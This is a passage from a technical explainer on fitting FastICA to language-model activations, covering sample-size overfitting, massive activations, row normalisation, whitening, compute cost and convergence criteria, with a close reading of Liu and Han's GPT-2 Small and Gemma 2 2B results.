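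Auddy and Yuan keep FastICA but replace its random start. They split the sample in two and estimate a d² × d² matrix of fourth-order moments from each half. The true matrix has rank d once the Gaussian part is subtracted, so they find the d most important directions of one estimate and project the other onto them. They then combine slices of the projected matrix with random weights to get a d × d matrix, and take its leading singular vector as a candidate start. They repeat this random combination at least order d² times and keep the candidate with the largest singular value. With order d² samples, this start is very likely to be within about 15 degrees of a true source, and the number of FastICA iterations needed after that grows only with log d.

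In simulations with Laplace sources and d = 150, they used 24,000 to 30,000 samples, or 1.1 to 1.3 times d². Their initialization gave smaller errors than an older version of the random-slice method, which needs about d³ samples. The obstacle for language models is memory. In single precision, one d² × d² matrix takes 1.4 terabytes at d = 768 and 113 terabytes at d = 2,304. Applying the method to a full layer would require avoiding storing that matrix.

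### Components that fit accidents of the sample

With too little data, FastICA can converge on a direction that describes a single token. A whitened activation has a length of about √d. If w points straight at one activation, that activation has a score of √d, while the others have scores that look like ordinary noise. The one large score adds

(√d)⁴/n = d²/n

to the excess kurtosis. At d = 768, this is 59 for 10,000 activations and 0.59 for a million. At d = 2,304, a million activations still leave 5.3. The resulting component has one striking top example and nothing that connects it to the next.

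Auddy and Yuan prove a consequence of this for kurtosis. If n is below some constant times d², the direction with the highest sample kurtosis is nearly perpendicular to every true source, even with a perfect optimiser. Their theorem assumes that source strength stays fixed as d grows. A source with κ = 297 would still stand out from spikes of 0.59 or 5.3, so weak sources are most at risk. Spikes on unusually long activations are worse, because an activation five times the normal length adds 625 times as much kurtosis, which is one reason to deal with outlier tokens before fitting.

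Log-cosh is much less sensitive than kurtosis to a single activation. With a million activations at d = 768, pointing w at one of them changes the sample kurtosis by about 120 standard errors, but the average log-cosh by only about half a standard error. Log-cosh can still fail with too few samples. In Auddy and Yuan's simulations with d = 25, FastICA with a negentropy contrast (the kind of measure that log-cosh approximates) performed poorly at 2,000 samples, or 3.2 times d².

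Overfitting can also involve many tokens at once. The extreme case is a sample of n activations with at least n − 1 dimensions. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) cites a result by Pires and Branco that, for any scatter plot, some two-dimensional projection of such a sample matches it, up to stretching, rotating and shifting. For GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, this happens with 769 activations or fewer.

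Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied how projections of purely Gaussian data behave as the sample grows. If d/n, the ratio of dimensions to samples, grows without limit, then for any distribution, some projection approximates it. If d/n settles at a fixed positive value, only some non-Gaussian shapes are possible. If d/n shrinks to zero, every projection looks Gaussian.

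A million activations are close to this last case, with d/n = 0.0008 for GPT-2 Small and 0.0023 for Gemma 2 2B. Spikes are still possible because one extreme value in a million can change the kurtosis substantially while barely changing the histogram. An n much larger than d protects the histogram's overall shape, but protecting the kurtosis requires n much larger than d².

Later work has made the middle case more precise. *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit* (Zhou and Montanari, 2022) derived outer limits on the shapes that Gaussian data allow at a fixed n/d. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) worked out which of these shapes a broad class of algorithms, including general gradient-based methods, can find. In the version of the result that ignores the sign of the scores, the reachable distributions lie within √(d/n) of a Gaussian,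 where distance is the smallest root-mean-square change to the scores that would make them Gaussian. For a million activations at d = 768, the limit is 0.028. A source that is zero 99% of the time and otherwise ±10 has a distance of about 1.2, so chance is not a plausible explanation for such a component.

### How far a million activations go

The numbers for the two models are as follows (all calculated):

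| | GPT-2 Small (d = 768) | Gemma 2 2B (d = 2,304) |
|---|---|---|
| d² | 0.59 million | 5.3 million |
| One million activations as a multiple of d² | 1.7 | 0.19 |
| Excess kurtosis of a one-token spike at n = 1 million | 0.59 | 5.3 |
| 20 to 30 times d² | 12 to 18 million | 106 to 159 million |

The last row is a rule of thumb from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. For ICA, EEG researchers often aim for a number of time points that is 20 to 30 times the square of the number of channels. The rule comes from experience with far fewer channels than a language model has dimensions, so the exact factor may not apply to language models. Still, it suggests that Liu and Han's sample is small for GPT-2 Small and very small for Gemma 2 2B.

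Collecting more activations is feasible. Storing 20d² activations from one layer in single precision takes about 36 gigabytes for GPT-2 Small and about a terabyte for Gemma 2 2B. FastICA only needs averages over the activations, so it can process them in batches instead of holding them all in memory. Even 159 million tokens is a small fraction of the number needed to train each Gemma Scope SAE.

It is impossible to collect more samples for the embedding matrix because the vocabulary fixes the number of rows. GPT-2 has 50,257 rows, or 0.085d², and a spike on a single vocabulary entry would have an excess kurtosis of about 12. Oyama and colleagues had more samples relative to d² for their word embeddings, with 253,854 words in 300 dimensions, or 2.8d².

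The alternative is to reduce d. Keeping only the 1,000 principal components of Gemma 2 2B's activations with the largest variance would lower d² to one million, so a million activations would match it. However, ICA could then find nothing outside those components, and a direction with low variance may still hold a feature. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) considers a simpler case, where certain directions are known in advance to contain only Gaussian noise and can be removed before the search, but nobody has a list of such directions for a language model's layer.

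### Neighbouring tokens

All of these results assume independent samples, but tokens from the same document aren't independent. Two activations from the same legal contract, for example, share a topic, a style and often whole phrases. Liu and Han sampled an average of 100 activations from each of 10,000 documents.

Taking many tokens from each document reduces the effective sample size more for some features than for others. Suppose a feature's scores have a correlation of 0.3 between any two tokens of the same document. With 100 tokens per document, the variance of the average score is then 1 + 99 × 0.3 ≈ 31 times what it would be for independent tokens. A million activations therefore estimate that average only as precisely as about 33,000 independent ones would. A feature for a single common word, such as "after", has a much lower correlation within documents, so its effective sample size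 shrinks much less.

Dependence between activations from the same document also creates spurious components that each fit a single document. If 100 activations from one document have whitened vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.3, pointing w at their average adds about 9.4d²/n to the excess kurtosis. For a million activations, this adds 5.6 at d = 768 and 50 at d = 2,304, well above the value for a single token. Such a component is harder to recognise than a spike because its top examples do have something in common.

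The remedy is to sample fewer tokens per document from more documents. This takes more computation per saved activation, because the model has to process the text before each sampled token even if the activations for that text aren't saved.

### Two checks

Checking whether a fit converged can't detect any of these problems. With row-normalised activations and the usual stopping rule, Liu and Han's fits converged on nine of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers with 1,000 activations, but on only eight with a million. Two other tests are more informative.

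The first is to measure kurtosis on held-out text. One fits μ, K and W on one set of documents, applies them unchanged to activations from other documents, and recomputes each component's excess kurtosis. A component that only fits a token or document in the first set should lose nearly all of its excess kurtosis. Ricci and colleagues' use of test images is a precedent. The text has to be split by document, because a document-specific component could pass if the held-out tokens came from documents in the fitting set.

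Small changes in κ don't matter in this test. For a source that is active on 1% of tokens and has κ = 297, the standard error with a million independent activations is about 6, so a fall to 290 would be unremarkable. Very rare features are harder to test, because a real feature that occurs in only three documents may be missing from the held-out set, and its component then looks like a product of chance. Searching for more text like those documents can settle such cases.

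The second test fits ICA to artificial data without any sources. One draws n Gaussian vectors with the mean and covariance of the layer's activations, runs the same whitening and FastICA code on them, and records the excess kurtosis of each component. These values are due to chance, so a real component with a value in the same range gives no evidence of non-Gaussian structure. Because whitening removes the covariance, a single control run can serve every layer with the same width, number of activations and number of components.

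The rows of a Gaussian control are independent, so it understates what chance can produce when the real activations come in clusters from the same documents. Running it with fewer rows gives a more cautious threshold. The control also can't separate sources from variation in the lengths of activations. If half of the whitened vectors had half the average squared length and the rest had one and a half times the average, every direction would have an excess kurtosis of 0.75 even with no sources in the data. A second control can account for this by keeping the length of each whitened activation and giving it a random direction.

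## Normalising and whitening the activations

ICA software computes the whitening matrix from the mean μ and covariance Σ of a layer's activations. An activation vector ten times as long as the others counts ten times as much in the mean and a hundred times as much in the covariance. Language models produce a few vectors far longer than that, and without some correction, these largely determine the whitening matrix.

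### Massive activations and attention sinks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described the most extreme values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They use "activation" to mean a single coordinate of the vector, and call it massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median size in its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence gives about 40,000 coordinates per layer, of which at most four are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. Going by the sizes they report, an ordinary vector in that layer has a length of roughly 25, and the vector at the first token has a length of about 3,000.

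In LLaMA2-7B, massive values always occur in the same two coordinates. The tokens that have them vary by model. In GPT-2, only the first token of the text has them. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break does too, and in Mistral-7B, so do other delimiters and words such as "and" and "of". The model needs these values, but they barely depend on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive values to zero, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, but replacing them with their averages changed almost nothing.

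Outlier dimensions, unlike massive activations, are coordinates with large values at many tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, none of the ten outlier dimensions contains massive activations. Outlier dimensions cause ICA less trouble because a coordinate that is large at nearly every token has a large mean, which centring removes, or a large variance, which whitening rescales.

Tokens with massive values are usually also attention sinks. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, using weights that sum to one. When no earlier token is useful, the weights must still sum to one, so the weight tends to go to an uninformative token such as the first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the massive values arise. One or two early blocks add them, the middle layers pass them along, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding the opposite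 values. In the feed-forward blocks responsible, the output on the affected coordinates grows with the square of the input's projection onto one shared direction. The coordinates therefore rise together in nearly fixed proportions, and the extreme tokens lie close to a single line.

The affected layers and coordinates differ between models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues locate the jump in layer 2 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and in layer 7 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also attributes it to one layer, whereas *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) puts it in the first layer of the LLaMA, GPT-2 and Qwen models it covers. The coordinates can also differ between training runs of the same model. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos compared three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different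 random seeds and found that no two shared any of their top three coordinates. Anyone fitting ICA to a new model should therefore plot the vector lengths layer by layer before choosing a remedy.

### What one extreme token does to ICA

Suppose that one token in 1,000 has the value 1,000 along some direction, and that the other tokens have mean 0 and variance 1 there. First tokens are about this common if every document is 1,024 tokens long. The variance along the direction is then about 1,000, and the rare token accounts for 99.9% of it. The excess kurtosis is 993, more than three times that of the "after" component in GPT-2 Small. The average log-cosh is 0.03, further from the Gaussian value than the average for a source active on 1% of tokens. By either measure this is one of the least Gaussian directions in the layer, so ICA is likely to return it early, as a component that marks the first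 token.

A single marker component does little harm because it removes only one dimension out of 768. The other scores must be uncorrelated with it, so their average at the rare token must equal their average elsewhere. Their reading directions are therefore perpendicular to the line from the ordinary tokens to the rare one, and ICA can't use the variation in ordinary text's activations along that line.

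The damage to the estimates is worse. A sample of 10,000 activations contains ten of the rare tokens, give or take three, so the estimated variance along the direction is uncertain by about a third. In LLaMA2-7B, an extreme token that deviates from the shared line by 1% of its length lies about 30 units from it, which is more than the length of an ordinary vector. A few hundred first tokens with slightly different proportions could therefore take up several more components.

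### Methods for heavy-tailed sources

In *Heavy-Tailed Analogues of the Covariance Matrix for ICA*, Anderson, Goyal and colleagues (2017) studied the extreme version of this problem, in which some sources have infinite variance. One of their test sources has a density proportional to (|x| + 1.5)^(−2.1). Its mean is finite but its variance isn't, so the sample variance grows by a factor of roughly forty for every hundredfold increase in data (calculated). The sample fourth moment grows even faster. A model's activations have finite variance, but when a few tokens supply most of it, estimates of these moments are unstable in a similar way.

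Their method replaces squares with absolute values. For each direction u, they take the average absolute projection E|u·x| instead of the variance. These averages define a convex region around the origin called the centroid body. For each data point x, they compute p(x), the point's distance from the origin as a multiple of the distance to the region's boundary in the same direction. They then shrink the point:

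y = (tanh p(x) / p(x)) · x.

Points near the origin hardly move, and very distant ones end up just inside the boundary. The inverse square root of the covariance of the shrunken points y gives a matrix B that makes the columns of the mixing matrix A perpendicular. Anderson and colleagues use the shrunken points only to find B, then apply B to the original data, which still follow x = As.

The second step, Gaussian damping, thins out the extreme points. It keeps each transformed point with probability exp(−‖x‖²/R²), with R set so that it discards about a quarter of the points. Once the mixing directions are perpendicular, this probability is a product of one factor per source, so independent sources remain independent. A hard cut-off on length would not preserve independence.

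Anderson and colleagues prove that ordinary covariance whitening can work even without finite variances. It makes the mixing directions nearly perpendicular but can leave them with very unequal lengths. In a ten-dimensional test with two heavy-tailed sources and 11,000 samples, the longest was 286 times the length of the shortest with covariance whitening and 18 times with the centroid body. But when all the sources had equally heavy tails, covariance whitening gave the better final result.

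The centroid body is impractical for a language model because finding p(x) requires solving a linear program for every point, and each program has as many unknowns as there are points. Damping takes little compute and would suit wide vectors. At d = 768, if damping keeps an ordinary whitened activation with probability 0.75, it keeps one five times as long with probability below 0.001. However, the experiments used at most about ten dimensions, so it is still unclear how well damping works on a layer of activations.

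### Row normalisation

Liu and Han chose a simpler remedy, which is to give every activation the same length before fitting. They divide each activation by its own length,

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ / max(‖xᵢ‖, ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and then centre, whiten and run FastICA as usual.

Anyone who later applies the reading map R to a new activation has to divide by its length and subtract the same mean first.

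Dividing each activation by its length limits how much any token can contribute. If first-token activations are 100 times as long as the others and make up one in 1,000, they supply 91% of the total squared length before normalisation and 0.1% after it.

The marker direction remains after normalisation because first tokens still cluster around one point on the unit sphere, far from the other activations. If ordinary activations are spread evenly over the sphere at d = 768, the direction towards that cluster has an excess kurtosis of about 190, so ICA may still return a marker component. However, the first tokens now account for less than half of the variance along that direction, and small deviations among them no longer dominate other directions.

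The table gives Liu and Han's results on GPT-2 Small under the standard stopping rule. Each cell shows how many of the 12 layers passed and the total number of FastICA iterations.

| Activations | Raw | Row-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 layers, 3,431 iterations | 9 layers, 2,177 iterations |
| 3,000 | 3 layers, 3,294 iterations | 5 layers, 3,155 iterations |
| 10,000 | 2 layers, 3,499 iterations | 6 layers, 3,206 iterations |
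| 100,000 | 7 layers, 3,224 iterations | 7 layers, 3,055 iterations |
| 1,000,000 | 2 layers, 3,492 iterations | 8 layers, 3,107 iterations |

Normalisation never reduced the number of layers that passed, and with a million activations it raised the number from two to eight. Liu and Han's headline figures, a 400% increase in passing layers and 21.5% fewer iterations, also include the effect of a more lenient stopping rule. Normalisation alone accounts for a 300% increase and 11% fewer iterations.

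The pattern across sample sizes is harder to explain. Raw activations did as well as normalised ones at 100,000 rows, but much worse at a million. With 12 layers and one figure per cell, some of this may be chance. The nine layers at 1,000 rows are also poor evidence of success, because FastICA easily overfits so small a sample. Liu and Han annotated only components from normalised activations, so their labels show that those components are often readable, but not that they are more readable than components from a converged raw fit.

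### What dividing by length changes

Row normalisation breaks the model x = As because the coordinates of a normalised activation cannot be exactly independent. Their squares sum to 1, so knowing all but one of them gives the size of the last. The effect is small for points spread evenly over a sphere in 768 dimensions, where the dependence measure h is 0.997, compared with 1 for independent scores.

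Strong features have a larger effect. If a feature supplies half of an activation's squared length when it is active, it shrinks every other score at that token to 71% of its previous value, which gives h ≈ 0.5 between that feature and the others. An h below 1 doesn't mislead ICA, because the condition κ₁ > 3(h − 1) then holds for every source with positive excess kurtosis. But scores no longer grow in proportion to a feature's strength. If a feature is perpendicular to the rest of the activation and equally long, doubling its strength raises its normalised value only from 0.71 to 0.89.

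Dividing each activation by its length also largely removes the dependence that differences in length create. When some raw activations are longer than others, all their scores tend to be large together, which pushes h above 1.

Whether the loss of length matters depends on what the model does with it. In the Llama and Qwen families, every attention or feed-forward block starts by normalising its input with RMSNorm, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues write as

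RMSNorm(h) = √d · h/‖h‖.

RMSNorm is row normalisation multiplied by a constant. In practice, learned weights then rescale each coordinate, but ICA finds the same components after any invertible linear change of coordinates. ICA on row-normalised activations therefore finds the same components as ICA on the next block's input. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates. Matching it exactly would mean subtracting this mean from each activation vector before dividing by its length. One direction would then have zero variance, leaving at most 767 components.

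Research on training supports treating extreme lengths as unrelated to meaning. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) explains massive values as a way to keep training stable. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so training signals (gradients) from all of them accumulate there, and a longer vector weakens those signals as they pass back through the normalisation step. McClendon and colleagues tested this by removing large coordinates one at a time, and found that the gradient at the sink changed in inverse proportion to the vector's overall size. The product of the two stayed between 0.89 and 0.95.

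An activation's length still affects how much later layers change its direction. Each block adds its output to the unnormalised residual stream, so the same output turns a short vector much further than a long one. Two activations with the same direction but different lengths have identical component scores, even though later layers may move them apart. Length also matters for interventions. The writing map D returns a vector on the normalised scale, so anyone putting an edited activation back into the model has to multiply it by the original length. The lengths therefore need to be saved separately, which adds one number per token.

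### Leaving the extreme tokens out

The most direct alternative is to delete the extreme tokens before fitting. Their vectors are nearly constant, so this loses almost no information about the text, and the remaining activations keep their lengths. In GPT-2, this means dropping the first position of every document, which removes about 1,000 of a million activations if documents are 1,024 tokens long. In models where delimiters and common words can also have extreme activations, it is safer to select by length, for example by dropping every vector more than ten times as long as the median, because dropping every "and" would discard many ordinary activations.

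The resulting components don't apply to the deleted tokens. Projecting a first token's activation onto them can produce very large scores, so a search for each component's top examples has to skip the deleted tokens too.

Liu and Han compared only raw and row-normalised activations. Refitting the raw data without first tokens would show how much of the improvement comes from removing a few extreme vectors and how much from equalising the lengths of the rest. If most of it comes from removing the extreme vectors, deleting first tokens would give similar convergence without putting the data on a sphere.

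### Small eigenvalues

Whitening divides the activations' coordinate along each principal axis by its standard deviation, so it magnifies the axes with the least variance most. An axis with a millionth of the variance of another is magnified a thousand times more. This is useful if the axis holds a weak feature, but if it holds only noise, whitening gives that noise the same variance as every other axis, and FastICA then has to find a component in it.

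Sampling error distorts the small eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Random-matrix theory predicts that if all the true eigenvalues are 1, the eigenvalues estimated from n independent activations of dimension d will range between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))². For a million activations, this range is 0.94 to 1.06 at d = 768 and 0.91 to 1.10 at d = 2,304, so whitening is accurate at this sample size. For 1,000 activations at d = 768, the range is 0.015 to 3.5. Some axes then appear to have almost no variance by chance, and whitening stretches them by a factor of about eight.

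Rounding is a second source of error, and massive values make it worse. In the LLaMA2-7B example, first tokens produce a variance of about 9,000 along their direction, while an ordinary coordinate has a variance of about 0.1. Single-precision arithmetic keeps roughly seven significant digits, so rounding errors in the covariance can reach about 0.0005. Errors of that size would exceed the variance of any axis with less than 1/200 of the ordinary variance. Computing the covariance in double precision or normalising the rows first avoids this.

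Experiments with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give some evidence that low-variance axes are worth keeping. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) trained SAEs with and without whitening on one middle layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Whitening raised the accuracy of classifiers that use a single SAE feature from about 76% to 81%. It also lowered the share of variance the SAEs reconstructed, from 81% to 77% for the standard type. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening may have led the SAEs to use capacity on noisy directions. On a test of whether removing a feature affects only the intended class, scores for the standard type rose from 0.02 to 0.10, but a second type of SAE showed no significant change. The results suggest that variance is a poor guide to which directions matter, although full-width ICA, unlike an SAE, can't ignore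 a noisy axis.

Sarawatula and Klindt add a small constant ε to each eigenvalue λ, so that whitening divides by √(λ + ε). This is a form of shrinkage, and it caps the magnification at 1/√ε. With FastICA it has a side effect. Axes with λ well above ε come out with variance close to 1, but an axis with λ = ε comes out with variance ½, so the data are no longer white. If the data are Gaussian with covariance C after this step, the FastICA update becomes

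w⁺ = E[g′(wᵀz)] · (C − I)w.

With exact whitening, C = I and the update is zero, as it should be for data without sources. With shrinkage, repeated updates turn w towards the most heavily shrunken axis, whose variance is furthest from 1. FastICA can then converge on an axis determined by the choice of ε. An ε far below the smallest eigenvalue is harmless, but a larger one could increase the number of converged components without finding any more structure.

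Dropping the low-variance axes avoids this side effect because the remaining data are exactly white, but it also removes any feature on those axes. Choosing how many to drop is the same problem as choosing how many components to fit. Extreme tokens should be handled first, because they distort rules based on a share of the variance. If first tokens account for 91% of the variance, keeping 95% of the total can preserve less than half of the variance of ordinary text.

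### Weighting the vocabulary

The embedding matrix raises a different problem, since it has one row for each vocabulary entry no matter how often the entry occurs. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, note that "the" makes up about 5.9% of English text and "isotropy" about 0.0000035%, yet ordinary whitening counts them equally. Rare words therefore dominate the mean and the covariance. Their remedy is to weight each word by its frequency p(w):

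μ = Σ p(w) w and Σ = Σ p(w) (w − μ)(w − μ)ᵀ,

where the sums run over the vocabulary. They tested this on a benchmark that compares a model's sentence similarities with human ratings. For GloVe, a set of word embeddings, the score was 46.2 without whitening, 52.2 with ordinary whitening and 66.9 with the weighted version.

Activations from the later layers need no such correction, because sampling token positions from text already includes each word in proportion to its frequency. When Yokoi and colleagues removed that weighting in BERT, an older language model, the score after whitening fell from 64.9 to 60.5.

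Liu and Han fitted ICA to the embedding matrices without weighting words by frequency. One of their components for Gemma 2 2B, labelled "Common Word", is among the five strongest for the word "bank". Word vectors are known to cluster by frequency, so this component may reflect a word's frequency more than its meaning. Frequency weighting would move the mean towards the common words and might weaken such a component.

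For ICA, however, weighting has a drawback that doesn't appear in tests of sentence similarity. To keep the data white, FastICA would have to use the same weights in its averages, and a few very common words would then dominate every estimate. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1/Σp(w)², the weight on "the" alone reduces GPT-2's 50,257 rows to the equivalent of fewer than 300. Every occurrence of "the" is the same row in the embedding matrix, whereas in the later layers each occurrence has its own context and adds a new activation.

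## Running FastICA and judging convergence

After whitening, FastICA must still find the rotation W. On a layer of a language model, each update takes trillions of operations, and a few rows of W often keep changing for as long as the fit runs. Faster hardware speeds up the updates but doesn't make those rows converge.

### The cost of one iteration

Let Z be the n × m matrix of whitened activations, with one row per activation. Two matrix products account for nearly all the arithmetic in one iteration of parallel FastICA. The first multiplies Z by Wᵀ to get the score of every component at every token, and the second multiplies the transposed matrix of tanh values by Z to get the averages for the update. Each takes about 2nm² operations, counting both multiplications and additions, so an iteration takes about 4nm². Making the rows of W perpendicular again takes some multiple of m³ operations,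 which is far fewer because n is much larger than m. Doubling the number of activations therefore doubles the number of operations, while doubling the width quadruples it. The table gives calculated values for a million activations at full width. The last column is for d = 5,120, a common width for models with around 30 billion parameters.

| | GPT-2 Small (d = 768) | Gemma 2 2B (d = 2,304) | d = 5,120 |
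|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per iteration | 2.4 × 10¹² | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Size of Z in single precision | 3.1 GB | 9.2 GB | 20.5 GB |
| 230 iterations on a CPU | 18 minutes | 2.7 hours | 13 hours |
| 230 iterations on a GPU | 27 seconds | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |

The times are rough estimates for one layer, assuming 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second for a desktop CPU and 2 × 10¹³ for a data-centre GPU. The figure of 230 iterations is close to the average per layer in Liu and Han's row-normalised fits of GPT-2 Small. Wider layers may need more. At these speeds, all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would take about three days on the CPU and under two hours on the GPU.

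### GPUs and memory

Liu and Han run parallel FastICA in PyTorch, which can use GPUs. They modified an existing open-source version to make it more numerically stable on activations. Running on a GPU makes the fit much faster because GPUs are well suited to large matrix products. The update is the same as on a CPU, so the fit needs as many iterations and can get stuck on the same rows.

Speed still affects convergence indirectly, because it makes a higher iteration limit practical. In Liu and Han's row-normalised fits with a million activations, the layers that met the usual stopping rule took well over 200 iterations on average (calculated from their totals). scikit-learn stops after 200 iterations by default, so some of these layers would have failed to converge under its default settings.

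Memory becomes the tighter limit in large models. ICA Lens' list of open problems, *Future projects*, says the current pipeline loads whole activation matrices into memory, which becomes a problem for models with 27 billion parameters or more. At d = 5,120, the scores and their tanh values each take as much space as Z, so together the three need over 60 GB for a million activations. The page suggests fitting on several machines, whitening the data in blocks, and moving activations between disk, CPU and GPU.

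Processing the activations in batches avoids this limit, because the program only has to keep running totals between batches, in an m × m matrix that takes 105 MB at m = 5,120. However, it has to reread all the data in every iteration. Reading 20.5 GB from a disk that delivers 5 GB per second takes about four seconds, and the arithmetic takes about five, so fitting in batches should take less than twice as long.

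Another option is an algorithm that updates as the data arrive, such as the one Ablin, Gramfort and colleagues (2018) derive for Infomax in *Stochastic algorithms with descent guarantees for ICA*.

Liu and Han also offer a tutorial on fitting a single layer of Qwen3.6-27B, from capturing the activations to building a local database for browsing the components. The largest model in Liu's collection of finished fits on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, is Qwen 3.5 9B Base.

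### Why a few rows keep moving

Under the usual stopping rule, a single row that still turns by 0.9 degrees per round is enough to fail a layer of 768.

Ablin, Cardoso and Gramfort (2017), in *Faster ICA under orthogonal constraint*, explain slow convergence by comparing FastICA with Newton's method. Newton's method divides the slope of the objective by its curvature to decide how far to move. For a rotation in 768 dimensions, the full table of curvatures has 294,528² entries and would take about 350 GB. Near a solution, FastICA in effect uses a shortcut. It treats each pair of components separately and turns them, in the plane they share, by an angle of about

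θᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ / (kᵢ + kⱼ), with kᵢ = | E[yᵢ tanh yᵢ] − E[1 − tanh² yᵢ] |.

Here yᵢ is the score of component i, and gᵢⱼ is the slope of the objective as the pair of components i and j rotates. The value of kᵢ is 0 for a Gaussian component and 0.89 for a component that is zero 99% of the time and ±10 otherwise.

The sum kᵢ + kⱼ equals the true curvature only if the components are independent, and one round then removes nearly all of the remaining error. If the sum is 50 times too large, each round removes only 2% of the error, and reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 340 rounds. If the sum is less than half the true curvature, every step overshoots by more than the original error, and the rows swing back and forth.

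Dependence between features can cause such mismatches. Suppose two components are each active on 1% of tokens, with values of ±10 and unrelated signs, and each is active on half of the other's active tokens. The true curvature is then 45% of what FastICA assumes, and reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 12 rounds (calculated). One such pair hardly matters, but in a full layer a component may overlap with many others. The shortcut also ignores how rotating one pair changes the slope for the other pairs.

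The problem with nearly Gaussian components is instead that their k is close to zero. A component with an excess kurtosis of 0.5 has k ≈ 0.03. If movement elsewhere in W shifts gᵢⱼ by 0.001, a pair of sparse components turns by 0.03 degrees, but a pair of these weak ones turns by about 1 degree, which is enough to fail the stopping rule. The weak pair turns further because rotating the two components together barely changes the objective.

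Rows can also get stuck at saddle points, where the slope is zero but a better solution exists nearby. For instance, two rows may each be an equal mixture of the same two sources. Turning them either way would improve both, but the slope is zero at the exact midpoint. *Robust Independent Component Analysis by Iterative Maximization of the Kurtosis Contrast* (Zarzoso and Comon, 2010) gives an example with 50 samples of two uniform sources. From one starting point, kurtosis-based FastICA stopped between the two solutions after 29 iterations, with a mean squared error of about 17% of a source's variance. The paper's method reached 0.6% in one iteration.

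A saddle point can mislead the stopping rule. Rows of the unmixing matrix can move away from it so slowly that they reach the iteration limit, or they can stop there and pass as converged. One can test a finished fit by taking the sum and difference of each pair of components' scores, dividing both by √2, and checking whether the results are less Gaussian than the original scores.

### Accepting a layer while some rows still move

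Liu and Han argue that the usual rule is too strict for exploratory work, because it discards hundreds of settled directions when only a few are unsettled. They still use it as the first test. If a layer fails within the iteration limit, they check the 95th percentile of the LIM values instead of the maximum, and accept the layer if that is below 0.0001. This p95 rule allows up to 38 rows to still be moving at m = 768, and up to 115 at m = 2,304. If a layer fails both tests, they refit it with half as many components.

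When a layer passes the p95 rule, Liu and Han keep all its components and flag each as stable or unstable according to its own LIM value. They still inspect the unstable components, since a row that converges slowly may have a recognisable pattern, but they avoid using them to support claims that depend on convergence. They save all the LIM values so that others can apply a stricter or looser cut-off.

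The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers pass under each rule at full width.

| Activations | Raw, strict rule | Raw, with p95 | Normalised, strict rule | Normalised, with p95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Liu and Han's headline 400% increase is the rise from 2 to 10 layers in the last row. Two of the eight extra layers pass only because the criterion is looser, and in those layers some rows were still changing at the end. The p95 rule helps least with small samples, and it adds no layers in the normalised fits with up to 10,000 activations. In those fits, more than 5% of the rows were therefore still changing in every layer that failed.

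The iteration counts are harder to interpret. With a million activations, the total falls from 3,492 (raw, strict rule) to 2,741 (normalised, with p95), and the p95 rule accounts for 366 of the 751 iterations saved. But if the p95 rule applies only after a layer has used up its iterations, it can't save any. The totals may count those layers only up to the round in which they first met the p95 rule. Someone fitting a new layer would get that saving only by stopping at that round, without waiting to see whether the layer would meet the strict rule.

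Whether a few unconverged rows matter depends on what they contain. All the rows are perpendicular, so if 730 have converged, the other 38 can only turn within the remaining 38-dimensional space. If the data in that space is nearly Gaussian, ICA can't identify directions in it anyway, and accepting the layer loses nothing. If some of the unconverged rows have high excess kurtosis, they may be strong features that overlap, and running more iterations or trying another optimiser is worthwhile. Liu and Han's random audit covered only converged components, so it provides no evidence about the flagged ones.

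### Convergence without recovery

Convergence can mean little, since FastICA converged on nine normalised layers with only 1,000 activations and needed fewer iterations in that setting than in any other.

Convergence was probably easy because the sample was so small. A row that points at a typical activation gets d/n, or 77%, of its variance from that one token. Its excess kurtosis is about 590, nearly twice that of the component for "after". The 1,000 whitened activations are almost perpendicular to one another, typically to within a degree, so each of the 768 rows can settle on a different token. These optima are well separated, and FastICA should reach them quickly, but we learn nothing about the model from a component that describes one token.

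This account is incomplete, because it should apply equally to raw activations, but only two raw layers converged with 1,000 rows. Rounding errors in whitening might explain the difference, since extreme tokens make these errors worse.

Even with enough data, a row can have a low LIM value before it has settled, because LIM compares only two consecutive rounds. A row that turns by 0.5 degrees per round has a LIM of 0.00004 and passes, although it would turn by 50 degrees in 100 rounds if it kept turning in the same direction. Comparing W with a copy from 50 rounds earlier would detect this slow drift, and the copy takes only 2.4 MB at m = 768.

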